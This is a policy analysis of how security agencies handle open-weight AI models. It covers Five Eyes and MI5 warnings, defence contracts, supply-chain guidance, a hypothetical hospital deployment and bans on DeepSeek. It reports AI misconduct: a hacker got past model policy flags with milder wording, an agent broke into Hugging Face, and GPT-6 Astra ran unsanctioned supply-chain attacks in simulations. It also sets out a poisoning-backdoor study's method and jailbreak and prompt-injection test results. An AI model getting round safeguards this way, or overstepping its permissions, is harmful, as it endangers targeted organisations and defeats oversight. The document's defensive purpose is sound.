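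The agencies mostly want organisations to do ordinary security work: disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install fixes faster, deal with old, unsupported software, restrict access to critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies admit that none of this is new. They also want defenders to use AI to find flaws earlier and spot unusual behaviour. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a summary for Australian readers, adds that leaders who delay risk financial loss, leaked data and regulatory penalties.

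The joint statement never mentions open-weight models or the release of any model. The agencies call on "vendors" to act and want secure design to become standard practice, which could cover AI companies, but they do not suggest that anyone withhold weights. Their advice works equally well against attackers using open or closed models. A company that installs fixes quickly is safer whether a hacker has downloaded DeepSeek's weights or bypassed a closed model's safeguards. The statement that Canada's and Australia's agencies signed is therefore a warning about AI misuse in general.

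### Whether the agencies have given up on containment

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew a much larger conclusion. He took the Five Eyes to believe that nobody can any longer reserve AI's offensive power for well-meaning users. He agreed, and added his own argument about open weights. Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026, was competitive on structured hacking tasks with closed models released one to two months earlier, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Such models could not run a whole campaign unaided, but they already helped experts work faster. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to spend less effort on export bans and compulsory guardrails.

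Uren's main example, however, involves closed models. The security firm OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker carelessly edited a CV on the machine used for the attacks, and often gave the models only vague instructions. The models usually complied when told that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past each flag by using milder wording. Uren thinks the same hacker could now carry out such attacks with Qwen 3.6, an open model, running locally.

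Keeping weights private did not protect those 14 companies, which lowers the marginal risk of open models for routine hacking like this. But Anthropic and OpenAI could have noticed a thousand suspicious sessions and closed the accounts, while nobody could monitor or cut off someone running Qwen at home. The case is little evidence about harder attacks, where closed models were well ahead by July.

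Uren's reading of the agencies' views goes further than their text. The agencies say that AI helps attackers, but they do not say that governments should stop trying to keep the most capable models from them. The two American signatories do not set export policy, but their government restricted Mythos 5 that same month, so it was still trying to contain these capabilities. *Thought for the week*, a column for privacy professionals by the lawyer Hengesbaugh, is closer to what the agencies wrote, because it treats the statement as a prompt for practical legal, compliance and business steps. Uren may still be right that containment will fail, but the evidence for that has to come from tests of models, and the agencies offered none.

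### MI5 on terrorists, weapons and AI itself

MI5's public warnings about AI became more specific between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, described terrorists using AI for propaganda and to study targets, and states using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He also thought AI systems acting without human control could one day threaten security, but was careful not to predict doom.

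In the next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest concern about AI misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he acknowledged this danger was still only a possibility.

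Even the observed cases provide little evidence about open release. Press accounts of the speech do not report how many cases there were, which models the suspects used or whether the models helped. The cases bear on the safeguards of closed models if the suspects were using ordinary chatbots. But if they had downloaded a model and removed its refusals, the cases would be some of the first direct evidence that terrorists want what open weights provide.

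McCallum came closest to asking for limits when expressing the fear, reported by CNN, that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" unless governments put effective guardrails around the technology. Such guardrails could include conditions on publishing weights, compulsory screening of DNA orders or stronger safeguards on closed models. Press reports do not record McCallum choosing between these or mentioning open-weight models.

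Filippa Lentzos of King's College London sees well-resourced groups and states as a more immediate biological concern than unsophisticated attackers, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" (quoted from a Guardian article in Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). Materials, equipment, practical know-how and a means of delivery remain serious obstacles for everyone else. If Lentzos is right, publishing weights matters less for this threat than McCallum's remark might suggest, since a capable state has other ways to get a strong model.

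In the speech, McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency. He wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers one agreed assessment where departments might otherwise offer competing ones. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reports that the centre will produce all-source assessments, which combine secret intelligence with other information.

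Through the centre, AISI and MI5 could find out whether people planning attacks are moving from hosted chatbots to downloaded models, which nobody has established in public. AISI can measure what a model can do but cannot see how criminals use it at home, while MI5 can learn what was on a suspect's laptop. It is not known whether the centre will look into this, and its customers are in government, so the public may never see the answer.

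### Warnings about hostile states

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre puts more weight on foreign governments. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, reports a 2026 lecture there by the centre's head. The centre judges that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. It again recommends that organisations improve their basic defences.

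The centre's forecast concerns known vulnerabilities, so an attacker would not need the best closed model to exploit them. Open models can already turn published fixes into attacks, and old equipment may never receive the fixes. The forecast therefore fits a world of widely available open models fairly well, but it covers AI-enabled attackers and ageing systems whatever models the attackers use.

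South Korea's intelligence service has warned about DeepSeek's app mainly because of how it handles personal data, so its complaint is about a foreign product rather than published weights.

### Why defence ministries want to hold the weights

Armed forces and intelligence services keep their most secret material on networks with no connection to the internet, where they can't use a chatbot that runs on an American company's computers. Using one outside those networks is still risky, because the questions alone can reveal what an agency is working on. The supplier or its government can also cut off the service, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

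| Arrangement | Use on an isolated network | Whose consent the ministry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Only if the supplier builds a separate copy inside it | The supplier's, for as long as the service lasts |
| Weights delivered under contract | Yes | The supplier's, at signing and for each new version |
| Published weights | Yes | Nobody's, apart from the terms of the licence |

France has publicly gone furthest with an intermediate arrangement. In December 2025, its armed forces ministry notified the French company Mistral AI of a three-year contract that lets the ministry run models on its own premises or in a private cloud, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The contract includes AI assistants and document-processing tools.

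The agreement extends beyond the armed forces. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) lists the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service among the bodies that can use it. Mistral promised to deploy its products on France's own infrastructure and to fine-tune models on defence data. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the work. According to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*, the ministry chose a framework agreement so it could add and adapt tools over time without depending on a single custom-built system.

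In April 2026, Mistral described joint research on robotics, automation and embedded systems with AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, and gave France's "technological independence" as an aim (Mistral, 2026). Embedded systems are computers built into equipment such as vehicles and drones. A model running on them has to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, so the ministry needs its own copy.

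Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, but its French defence contract is a weaker argument for open release than it seems. France needs possession of the weights and a supplier under French law. It could have both even if Mistral stopped publishing weights, because a company can install a closed model on a customer's machines and let the customer fine-tune it.

States without a domestic developer like Mistral have a stronger interest in open release. Ukraine, which adapted Google's Gemma, could ask an American company for a private copy of a closed model, but the company or the US government could refuse. Ukraine can use published weights without permission from either. Adversaries can do the same, as the Chinese military allegedly did with Meta's models, so a defence ministry that benefits from open release also has to consider how its opponents benefit.

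### Why they seldom ask for limits in public

The best-documented explanation is that the services prefer stronger defences. The Five Eyes agencies and the head of Britain's cyber centre all responded to AI threats by telling organisations to improve their security. McCallum's speech covered AI as part of technological resilience, one of three kinds of resilience it discussed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*. This does not prove that the services considered and rejected limits on release. A letter to boards of directors was unlikely to discuss such limits, because boards have no say over what Moonshot AI publishes.

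Preferring faster fixes to limits on publication makes sense if hostile states are the main opponent. In Commey's illustrative model, withholding weights does least against sophisticated attackers, because they soon find a substitute. If states are behind three-quarters of attacks on British infrastructure, limiting publication would do little against most of them, while faster fixes would help against all. This inference combines two separate sources, and it may not hold when states hire criminals, who may have no good substitute for a published model. According to CNN, McCallum said Russia paid criminals to act for it after more than 1,000 of its foreign staff were expelled.

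Their remit also gives them little reason to speak up, as the public record partly shows. Britain's cyber centre advises organisations on defending their networks, and MI5's new centre will assess threats for government. McCallum left it to governments to set guardrails. British law also doesn't reach most of the companies that would have to comply. It is only an inference that officials keep quiet for these reasons, and McCallum has spoken about whether humanity can handle machines cleverer than itself despite his remit.

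The need for every signatory's agreement also constrains joint statements, though the evidence for this is again indirect. Six agencies from five governments had to sign the June text, and any of them could presumably have struck out a sentence on open weights, whereas advice to install fixes is uncontroversial.

Of the explanations proposed for the services' silence, the one with the least evidence is that they use open models themselves. McCallum confirmed in 2025 that British services use AI in their work, but did not confirm which models. The French contract shows what one defence ministry wants, but does not explain why an intelligence service in another country stays quiet. An agency could also use today's open models and still want the next, more dangerous one withheld.

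Secrecy is a more plausible reason, though also an inference. An agency that has caught someone using a particular open model may not want to reveal how it found out, and a public warning could advertise the model to others. Officials can instead argue for limits privately to ministers. AISI's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 became public because the prime minister's office released it, and the intelligence services may have written letters that nobody has published.

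## Cybersecurity agencies' guidance on choosing and running open models

Cybersecurity agencies also advise organisations that want to run AI models themselves. Their advice addresses risks to the organisation running the model. A hospital's downloaded model, for example, might let an attacker in, leak patients' records or give bad answers. Most objections to open release concern a different risk, that somebody will download a model and use it to attack others, such as a hospital.

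### How a downloaded model can harm its user

Some model files contain malicious code. Certain file formats for storing a model's weights can also hold instructions, which a computer carries out when somebody loads the model, so opening the file may be enough to install malware. In guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, cites research showing that people were still uploading malicious files to popular sharing sites in 2025 without setting off the sites' security checks. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that American state, knows of incidents in which people downloaded malicious models from widely used sites. Attackers can also hide fragments of malware in the weights themselves, which antivirus software may not scan.

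A user may also get an altered copy of a genuine model. Anyone can retrain an open model and upload the result under a similar name. An intruder on a sharing site could also replace the original file. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so the tampering might not need a human attacker.

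GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro refuse malicious requests inconsistently, which is a problem for the organisations that use them as well as for the public. An organisation that gives staff or customers access to such a model has to add its own filters. Models can also follow text in a document as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. For example, a hidden line of text in a referral letter could make a hospital's model leave a diagnosis out of its summary. If researchers find a new fault of this kind, no supplier will repair the copy on the hospital's servers.

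A backdoor is harder to find than any of these because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means slipping altered documents into a model's training text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

### The data-poisoning study

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

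The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To separate the effects of model size and amount of text, the researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

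The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The team judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably broken, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

The next table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the text, a share used in earlier research. The figures assume 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the study's average.

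| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |

One person could write 250 web pages but could hardly write 155,000. Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data in two other experiments. In one, they continued training an existing model, Pythia, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger and refuse the rest.

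The study did not show that any published model has a backdoor. It assumed that the attacker's documents reach the training text, so it did not test whether developers' filters would catch them. The largest model it trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models of 2026. Gibberish is also mild and obvious sabotage. The study used it because it can be measured without the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The more worrying backdoor, which switches off refusals, came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which outsiders may find harder to reach than the web.

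Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. When the team trained the poisoned Pythia models this way for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger gradually worked less often. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. The evidence supports little more than AISI's summary that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed".

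The finding also applies to closed models, since their developers train on web text too. For someone choosing an open model, it means checking the download is not enough. A poisoned model can come from an honest developer in a safe file format, and it may pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

### What the agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate revised the supply-chain guidance on 5 March 2026 with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform, according to the list of changes in the directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Canada's Cyber Centre promotes the guidance in its *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*. The South Korean signatory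 is the intelligence service that warned about DeepSeek's app.

Australia has more detailed rules in its Information Security Manual, a catalogue of numbered security measures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) added measures on the source and integrity of models, access to them and how often people can query them. The current text, in the Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), applies these measures to systems at every level from unclassified to top secret.

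The UK's main document is the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which builds on guidelines the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, published its *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* in April 2024. The guide is old for this field, but CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, was still referring readers to it in February 2026.

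| | Joint guidance | Australia's manual | British Code | French guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use: source | Trusted, transparent sources; hashes or signatures | Verify the source and integrity of the weights | Assess the supplier; justify using a poorly documented model | Assess confidence in outside libraries and data |
| Before use: files and tests | Formats that cannot run code; scanners; performance tests | Formats that cannot run code; scan files before storing them | Run the model's evaluations again | Safetensors, never pickle; security audit |
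| During use | Monitor inputs and outputs | Limits on access and query rates; central logs | Only the permissions needed; human oversight | Isolated environments; filters; no critical automatic actions |
| Afterwards | Repeat the tests; keep a registry of approved versions | Investigate odd performance | Recovery plan; a known good state to restore; secure disposal | Check files regularly; keep a way to work without AI |
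| Legal force | Advice | Not binding unless a law or lawful direction requires it | Voluntary | Not binding unless a regulation requires it |

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, did not sign the joint guidance. Information Age's *NCSC releases guidelines for secure AI development* lists German cybersecurity officials on the panel that launched the 2023 guidelines, which cover supply chains, protection of deployed models, logging and updates. ANSSI refers readers to the BSI, among others, on topics its own guide leaves out, such as training data quality.

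None of these documents is itself law. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) says organisations must follow the manual only if legislation or a lawful direction compels them to. Federal agencies are under more pressure than private firms. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs told agencies to implement the manual's recommendations and said they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

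The British Code uses "shall" for its requirements, but they apply only to organisations that choose to adopt it. The British government planned to turn the Code into an international standard through ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative*, the French original of the guide, describes its recommendations as non-binding unless a regulation makes them binding. One exception is hosting, where French public administrations must apply a rule from the government's cloud policy.

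### A hospital that runs its own model

Suppose a hospital wants an open model to summarise patients' letters on its own servers, so that no records leave the building. Together, the agencies' guidance documents give it a workable procedure, though no single document covers every step.

The hospital starts with a risk analysis, which ANSSI recommends doing before any training begins. It lists everything connected to the model and assesses what a wrong or malicious answer could do. A bad summary wastes time if a doctor checks it against the letter, but could hurt a patient if nobody does.

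The next step is to choose a model. The first check in the University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for the university's staff, is that the publisher is real and has a traceable history. Under the British Code, an organisation must justify in writing its choice of any model that is not well documented. Most developers of open models keep their training data private, so a hospital that followed the Code strictly would have to write a justification for almost every model it considered.

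The hospital downloads the files to a quarantined machine and compares their hashes with those the developer published. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The hospital should get the developer's hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who replaced the file could also replace a hash posted next to it. The hospital accepts weights only in a format such as safetensors, which stores them without executable code, and scans everything else in the package, including any scripts. If the model passes these checks, the hospital records the exact version in its register of approved models.

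A matching hash proves only that the hospital has the file the model's developer published. The joint guidance acknowledges that such checks cannot detect changes made before publication, so a model poisoned during training would pass. One suggested remedy is to rebuild a model from its published components, but no hospital could afford to do that with a large model, even if the developer had released the training data.

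The British Code requires users to repeat the evaluations of a released model themselves, and ANSSI recommends that specialists audit the system before it goes live. If the hospital tries 1,000 typical letters and finds no serious errors, it can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors on such letters is below 0.3%. The test would not detect a trigger phrase that appears in none of the 1,000 letters.

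The joint guidance also suggests fine-tuning or compressing a model before use, which can disrupt hidden malware and weaken some backdoors. Souly and colleagues' results partly support this, since clean training weakened their trigger. But fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the hospital would have to test the altered model again.

Since no test can rule out a backdoor, the hospital has to limit the damage one could do. It runs the model on a part of its network with no route to the internet, so that a compromised model cannot send records out. Only staff who need summaries can use the model, and a cap on queries stops any one account from going through the whole archive. A central log records who used the model and what went wrong, and filters check its inputs and outputs. ANSSI also advises against sharing the graphics processors that run the model with unrelated applications,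 because the processors handle the same sensitive data.

ANSSI warns that a trained model cannot enforce different users' access rights to its training data, and that anyone with access to the model might be able to extract that data. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on its own records, a receptionist could obtain psychiatric notes by asking the right question. It is safer to leave the records in a database with ordinary access controls and give the model only those that the person asking may see. Fine-tuning would also make the hospital a "Developer" under the British Code, which adds duties such as documenting the system's design and keeping training separate from live use.

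More precautions apply if the model also takes actions, such as booking scans. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends giving every AI agent its own identity and listing its owner, purpose, tools and permissions in a register. It also recommends treating outside material that an agent reads, such as an incoming letter, as untrusted throughout, and having a person approve any sensitive or high-impact action before an application takes it. ANSSI also wants a person to approve critical actions, such as those with a physical effect on people.

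Once the system is running, the hospital repeats its tests, looks for odd outputs and follows news of the model. Under the British Code, it should have a recovery plan and a known good state to restore if a serious fault emerges. An earlier copy of the same model will not help if the fault was there from the start, so the hospital needs a second approved model or, as ANSSI recommends, a way to do the work without AI. When it retires the model, it also has to dispose of the data. The Australian manual recommends securely deleting prompts and answers whenever a user removes a chat session.

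All this is a lot of work for a hospital that may already struggle to keep its ordinary software up to date. A large hospital group could manage it, but a small hospital would probably have to pay a specialist. It would then depend on a supplier again, though it could change suppliers without changing models.

### The NCSC's letter to the Treasury Committee

The NCSC also advised Parliament on frontier models in the summer of 2026. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to the NCSC on 25 June, three days after the Five Eyes agencies' joint warning. The NCSC's reply (*Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026) is dated 16 July. The committee published both letters on 2 September.

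Hillier wrote to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority about the same subject that day. The Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), replied on 9 July that Hillier had "rightly" noted the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI, and pointed to the Bank's new report on financial stability. The choice of recipients suggests that the committee was mainly concerned about attacks on banks and markets. The title of the NCSC's letter refers to frontier AI models in general, so the title alone is not evidence that the letter objects to open weights.

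The NCSC's public advice on frontier models that summer was about how to control them during use. Organisations that use AI to search for software flaws should do so in a secure environment and limit what the model can access, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* adds that users of hosted models should consider where the computers are and whose laws apply, which a hospital running a model on its own servers would already know. On 4 August the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called recent cases of models taking unsanctioned actions on the open internet a "serious reminder" of the risks, the UK Defence Journal reported.

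### Taking open models as given

The agencies' advice assumes that open models will be available and that organisations will want to use them. The British Code covers both open-source and proprietary models, and ANSSI's risk analysis for the Paris AI summit calls for supply-chain precautions with both kinds of component. The Australian Signals Directorate has written general advice for organisations that host AI themselves. The joint guidance tells organisations to treat everything they download from the web as untrusted, but it gives this as a reason to check models rather than avoid them.

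This is a sensible assumption for agencies that defend networks and have no say over what a foreign laboratory publishes. A hospital with good reason to keep its records on site needs advice on how to do so safely. These precautions mostly protect the hospital from its own copy of the model. They do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded another copy, so a country would still need a separate response to that threat even if every organisation followed the guidance.

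The agencies also leave users to decide which developers to trust. The joint guidance tells organisations to consider who owns and controls a supplier, and that this may change. It names no country, although most of the strongest open models are Chinese. A hospital that uses a hash to confirm that a file came from DeepSeek must still decide whether to trust DeepSeek. Some governments have banned DeepSeek for their own staff.

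## Bans on Chinese AI and concern about dangerous capability

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Italy ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data the same month. By 4 April, ten countries and territories had taken measures against DeepSeek's products, according to *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) by NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency. These are origin-based restrictions, which limit an AI product because of the country or company it comes from. A capability-based restriction would limit a model because of what it can do, and would apply to American and Chinese models alike.

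### What each government restricted

Most of the measures apply only to a government's own staff and devices. They cover DeepSeek's app and website, and the rules that mention downloaded weights mostly exempt them.

| Government | Date | Legal basis | App and hosted service | Downloaded weights | Who or what it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Covered | Not covered | DeepSeek's companies |
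| Taiwan, first ban | Before 4 February 2025 | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Government departments |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Direction 001-2025 under the Protective Security Policy Framework | Covered | Two states' versions exempt local use | Federal bodies' systems and devices |
| South Korea, government | 6 February 2025 | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Official devices |
| South Korea, privacy regulator | 17 February to 28 April 2025 | Personal data law | New app downloads only | Not covered | DeepSeek |
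| Canada | By 4 April 2025 | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Government devices |
| India | By 4 April 2025 | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Czech Republic, warning | 9 July 2025 | Section 12(1) of the Cyber Security Act | Covered, including the API | Exempt if cut off from DeepSeek's servers | Operators of critical and important systems |
| Czech Republic, ban | 9 July 2025 | Government Resolution 537 | Selected products | Unclear | State-owned devices |
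| Belgium | 11 September 2025 | Ministerial circular | Covered | Unclear | Federal government services |
| Taiwan, wider ban | November 2025 | Unclear | All Chinese-developed AI | No known exemption | All government agencies |

Canada and India appear on NÚKIB's list without dates or details. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) classifies Canada's measure as a ban covering government devices.

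Only the measures from the Italian and South Korean privacy regulators in the table target DeepSeek itself. On 28 January the Italian regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU law did not apply to it. Its website still worked in Italy, however, and the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) prohibited the company from processing the data of anyone in Italy through its service. The order does not affect an Italian firm that runs the weights on its own machines, because the firm is not using that service. The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*.

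DeepSeek cooperated more with the South Korean regulator. It suspended its app, although The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reported that this stopped only new downloads. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent what Korean users typed to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the regulator recommended that the company delete those prompts and appoint a representative in the country. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The company had reason to take the regulator seriously, since Christakis notes that the regulator had previously ordered firms to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data. Separately, the government blocked DeepSeek on official devices, as Lim's *South Korea’s government is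 the latest to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025) reported on 6 February.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* summarises the federal direction as covering DeepSeek "products, applications and web services". Two states that followed it, South Australia and Victoria, make an exception for open model weights. The South Australian Government and the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* both exempt an open model if its whole codebase is available for inspection, it runs on a government system and officials have taken suitable precautions. A copy on a contractor's servers does not obviously qualify. According to the law firm Mallesons, the federal government's model contract clauses forbid suppliers to use a banned AI system anywhere in their supply chain. In October 2025 Home Affairs introduced a general list of banned products.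 Federal bodies must remove anything the department adds to it, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework*, so Australia could now restrict another Chinese model without a new direction.

NÚKIB's warning is the most explicit about weights. It does not apply to DeepSeek's open-source language models if their entire source code is public and they run locally with no way of contacting DeepSeek's servers. NÚKIB plainly had DeepSeek's published models in mind, although the first condition, read literally, might exempt nothing, because most developers of open models do not publish their training code. The second condition takes some work to meet. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, by a Czech university's security team, cautions that even a local model can send requests over the internet unless somebody blocks them. Such requests would come from the software that runs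 the weights.

The Czech warning is also weaker than a ban. NÚKIB explains in its guidance for regulated bodies, *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025), that operators of critical systems must include the threat in their risk analysis and respond to it. The warning places no duty on members of the public. The ban itself is a government resolution of 9 July, which covers state-owned devices.

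Taiwan's first ban covered DeepSeek's services in government departments, according to The New Daily (2025). The Tribune's *Chinese CCP-influenced AI sparks outrage as Taiwan imposes government-wide ban* reported that Taiwan extended the ban to all Chinese-developed AI in November 2025. Its National Security Bureau had tested five Chinese apps for 15 indicators of poor security, such as taking more data than the app needs. Alibaba's Tongyi, which uses the company's Qwen models, showed 11 of them, Doubao and Yuanbao ten each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight, according to Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek, which had the fewest, was the only one of the five that the other governments had restricted.

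Taiwan's wording would also cover Kimi and GLM. No government in the table is publicly known to have restricted Kimi, Qwen or GLM by name in 2026, even after testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small company networks. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that Kimi's rise had revived efforts inside the US administration to restrict Chinese models.

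In another order against DeepSeek in October, the Department of Homeland Security told 102 civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' applications built on its technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The department cited the risk of federal data reaching China. An application that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server need not send anything to China, so the order seems broader than this reason justifies. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects these third-party applications to be hard to track.

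### Two concerns about the same model

South Korea's National Intelligence Service set out much of the case against Chinese AI in a statement on 9 February 2025. It said DeepSeek's app recorded typing patterns that can identify a person, communicated with Chinese companies' servers and used everything people entered as training data, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data*. The service also found that advertisers had unlimited access to users' data and that Chinese law let the government demand it, The Korea Times (2025) reports. The chatbot's answers also varied with the language of the question. It said kimchi comes from Korea when asked in Korean, and from China when asked in Chinese.

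*South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* (Kim, 2025) describes the agency's warning as one against the open model R1, but nearly all the findings concern the hosted service. Only the answers about kimchi could come from the model's weights.

NÚKIB cites a 2017 Chinese law that requires every citizen and organisation to support national intelligence work and keep it confidential. It also cites 2021 rules that require technology makers to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days and forbid them to tell foreigners. The agency bases its argument on these laws, the weak security of DeepSeek's app and China's record, including a hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry that began in 2022. Its published reasons do not include a case of Chinese agents using DeepSeek's data, but it also relied on classified information, which outsiders cannot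 assess.

Officials who worry about where a model comes from may also suspect that it has hidden behaviour. A developer under pressure from its government could plant a backdoor, for instance by poisoning its own training data.

Concern about dangerous capability is about what anyone could do with a model, regardless of which country it came from. If a Czech ministry runs R1 on a server with no outside connection, DeepSeek never receives the officials' questions and so cannot hand them over. But a criminal who downloads the same model gets the same privacy, so running it locally protects the ministry's data without preventing misuse. DeepSeek's app is safer in terms of misuse, because the company can see what people ask and close their accounts.

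The two concerns can also lead governments to focus on different models. In late 2025 CAISI published scores for several models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5% of them, DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%, and DeepSeek's original R1 solved 16.7%. A government worried about origin would restrict the two DeepSeek models but not gpt-oss, which a government worried about hacking would examine first.

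### Whether origin matters for weights too

Some faults in a Chinese model remain when it runs locally. Christakis reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek models on local machines, where no filter on the company's servers could affect the results. Some tests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Others used prompt injection to try to hijack an AI agent working on a user's task.

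| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with openly malicious requests after well-known jailbreaks | 94–100% | 5–12% |
| Sent phishing emails after an attacker hijacked the agent | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (GPT-5) |
| Tried to send out users' login details after a hijacking | 37% (R1-0528) | 4% (average of GPT-5 and Opus 4) |

DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, so a ministry that used one to summarise foreign news might get slanted summaries without noticing. The security company WithSecure ranked R1 17th of 19 models for resistance to prompt injection. A ministry that let such a model read incoming mail and act on it would be taking a real risk, even if it ran the model without any connection to DeepSeek.

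Defenders of open Chinese models can reply that these are faults in particular models, and that officials should test for them in models from any country. The hijacking tests compared DeepSeek's open models with closed ones from two of the best-funded American developers, so the gap may reflect money and priorities more than nationality. Political slant also varies considerably. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win, but anyone with the weights can repeat its tests on the Chinese models.

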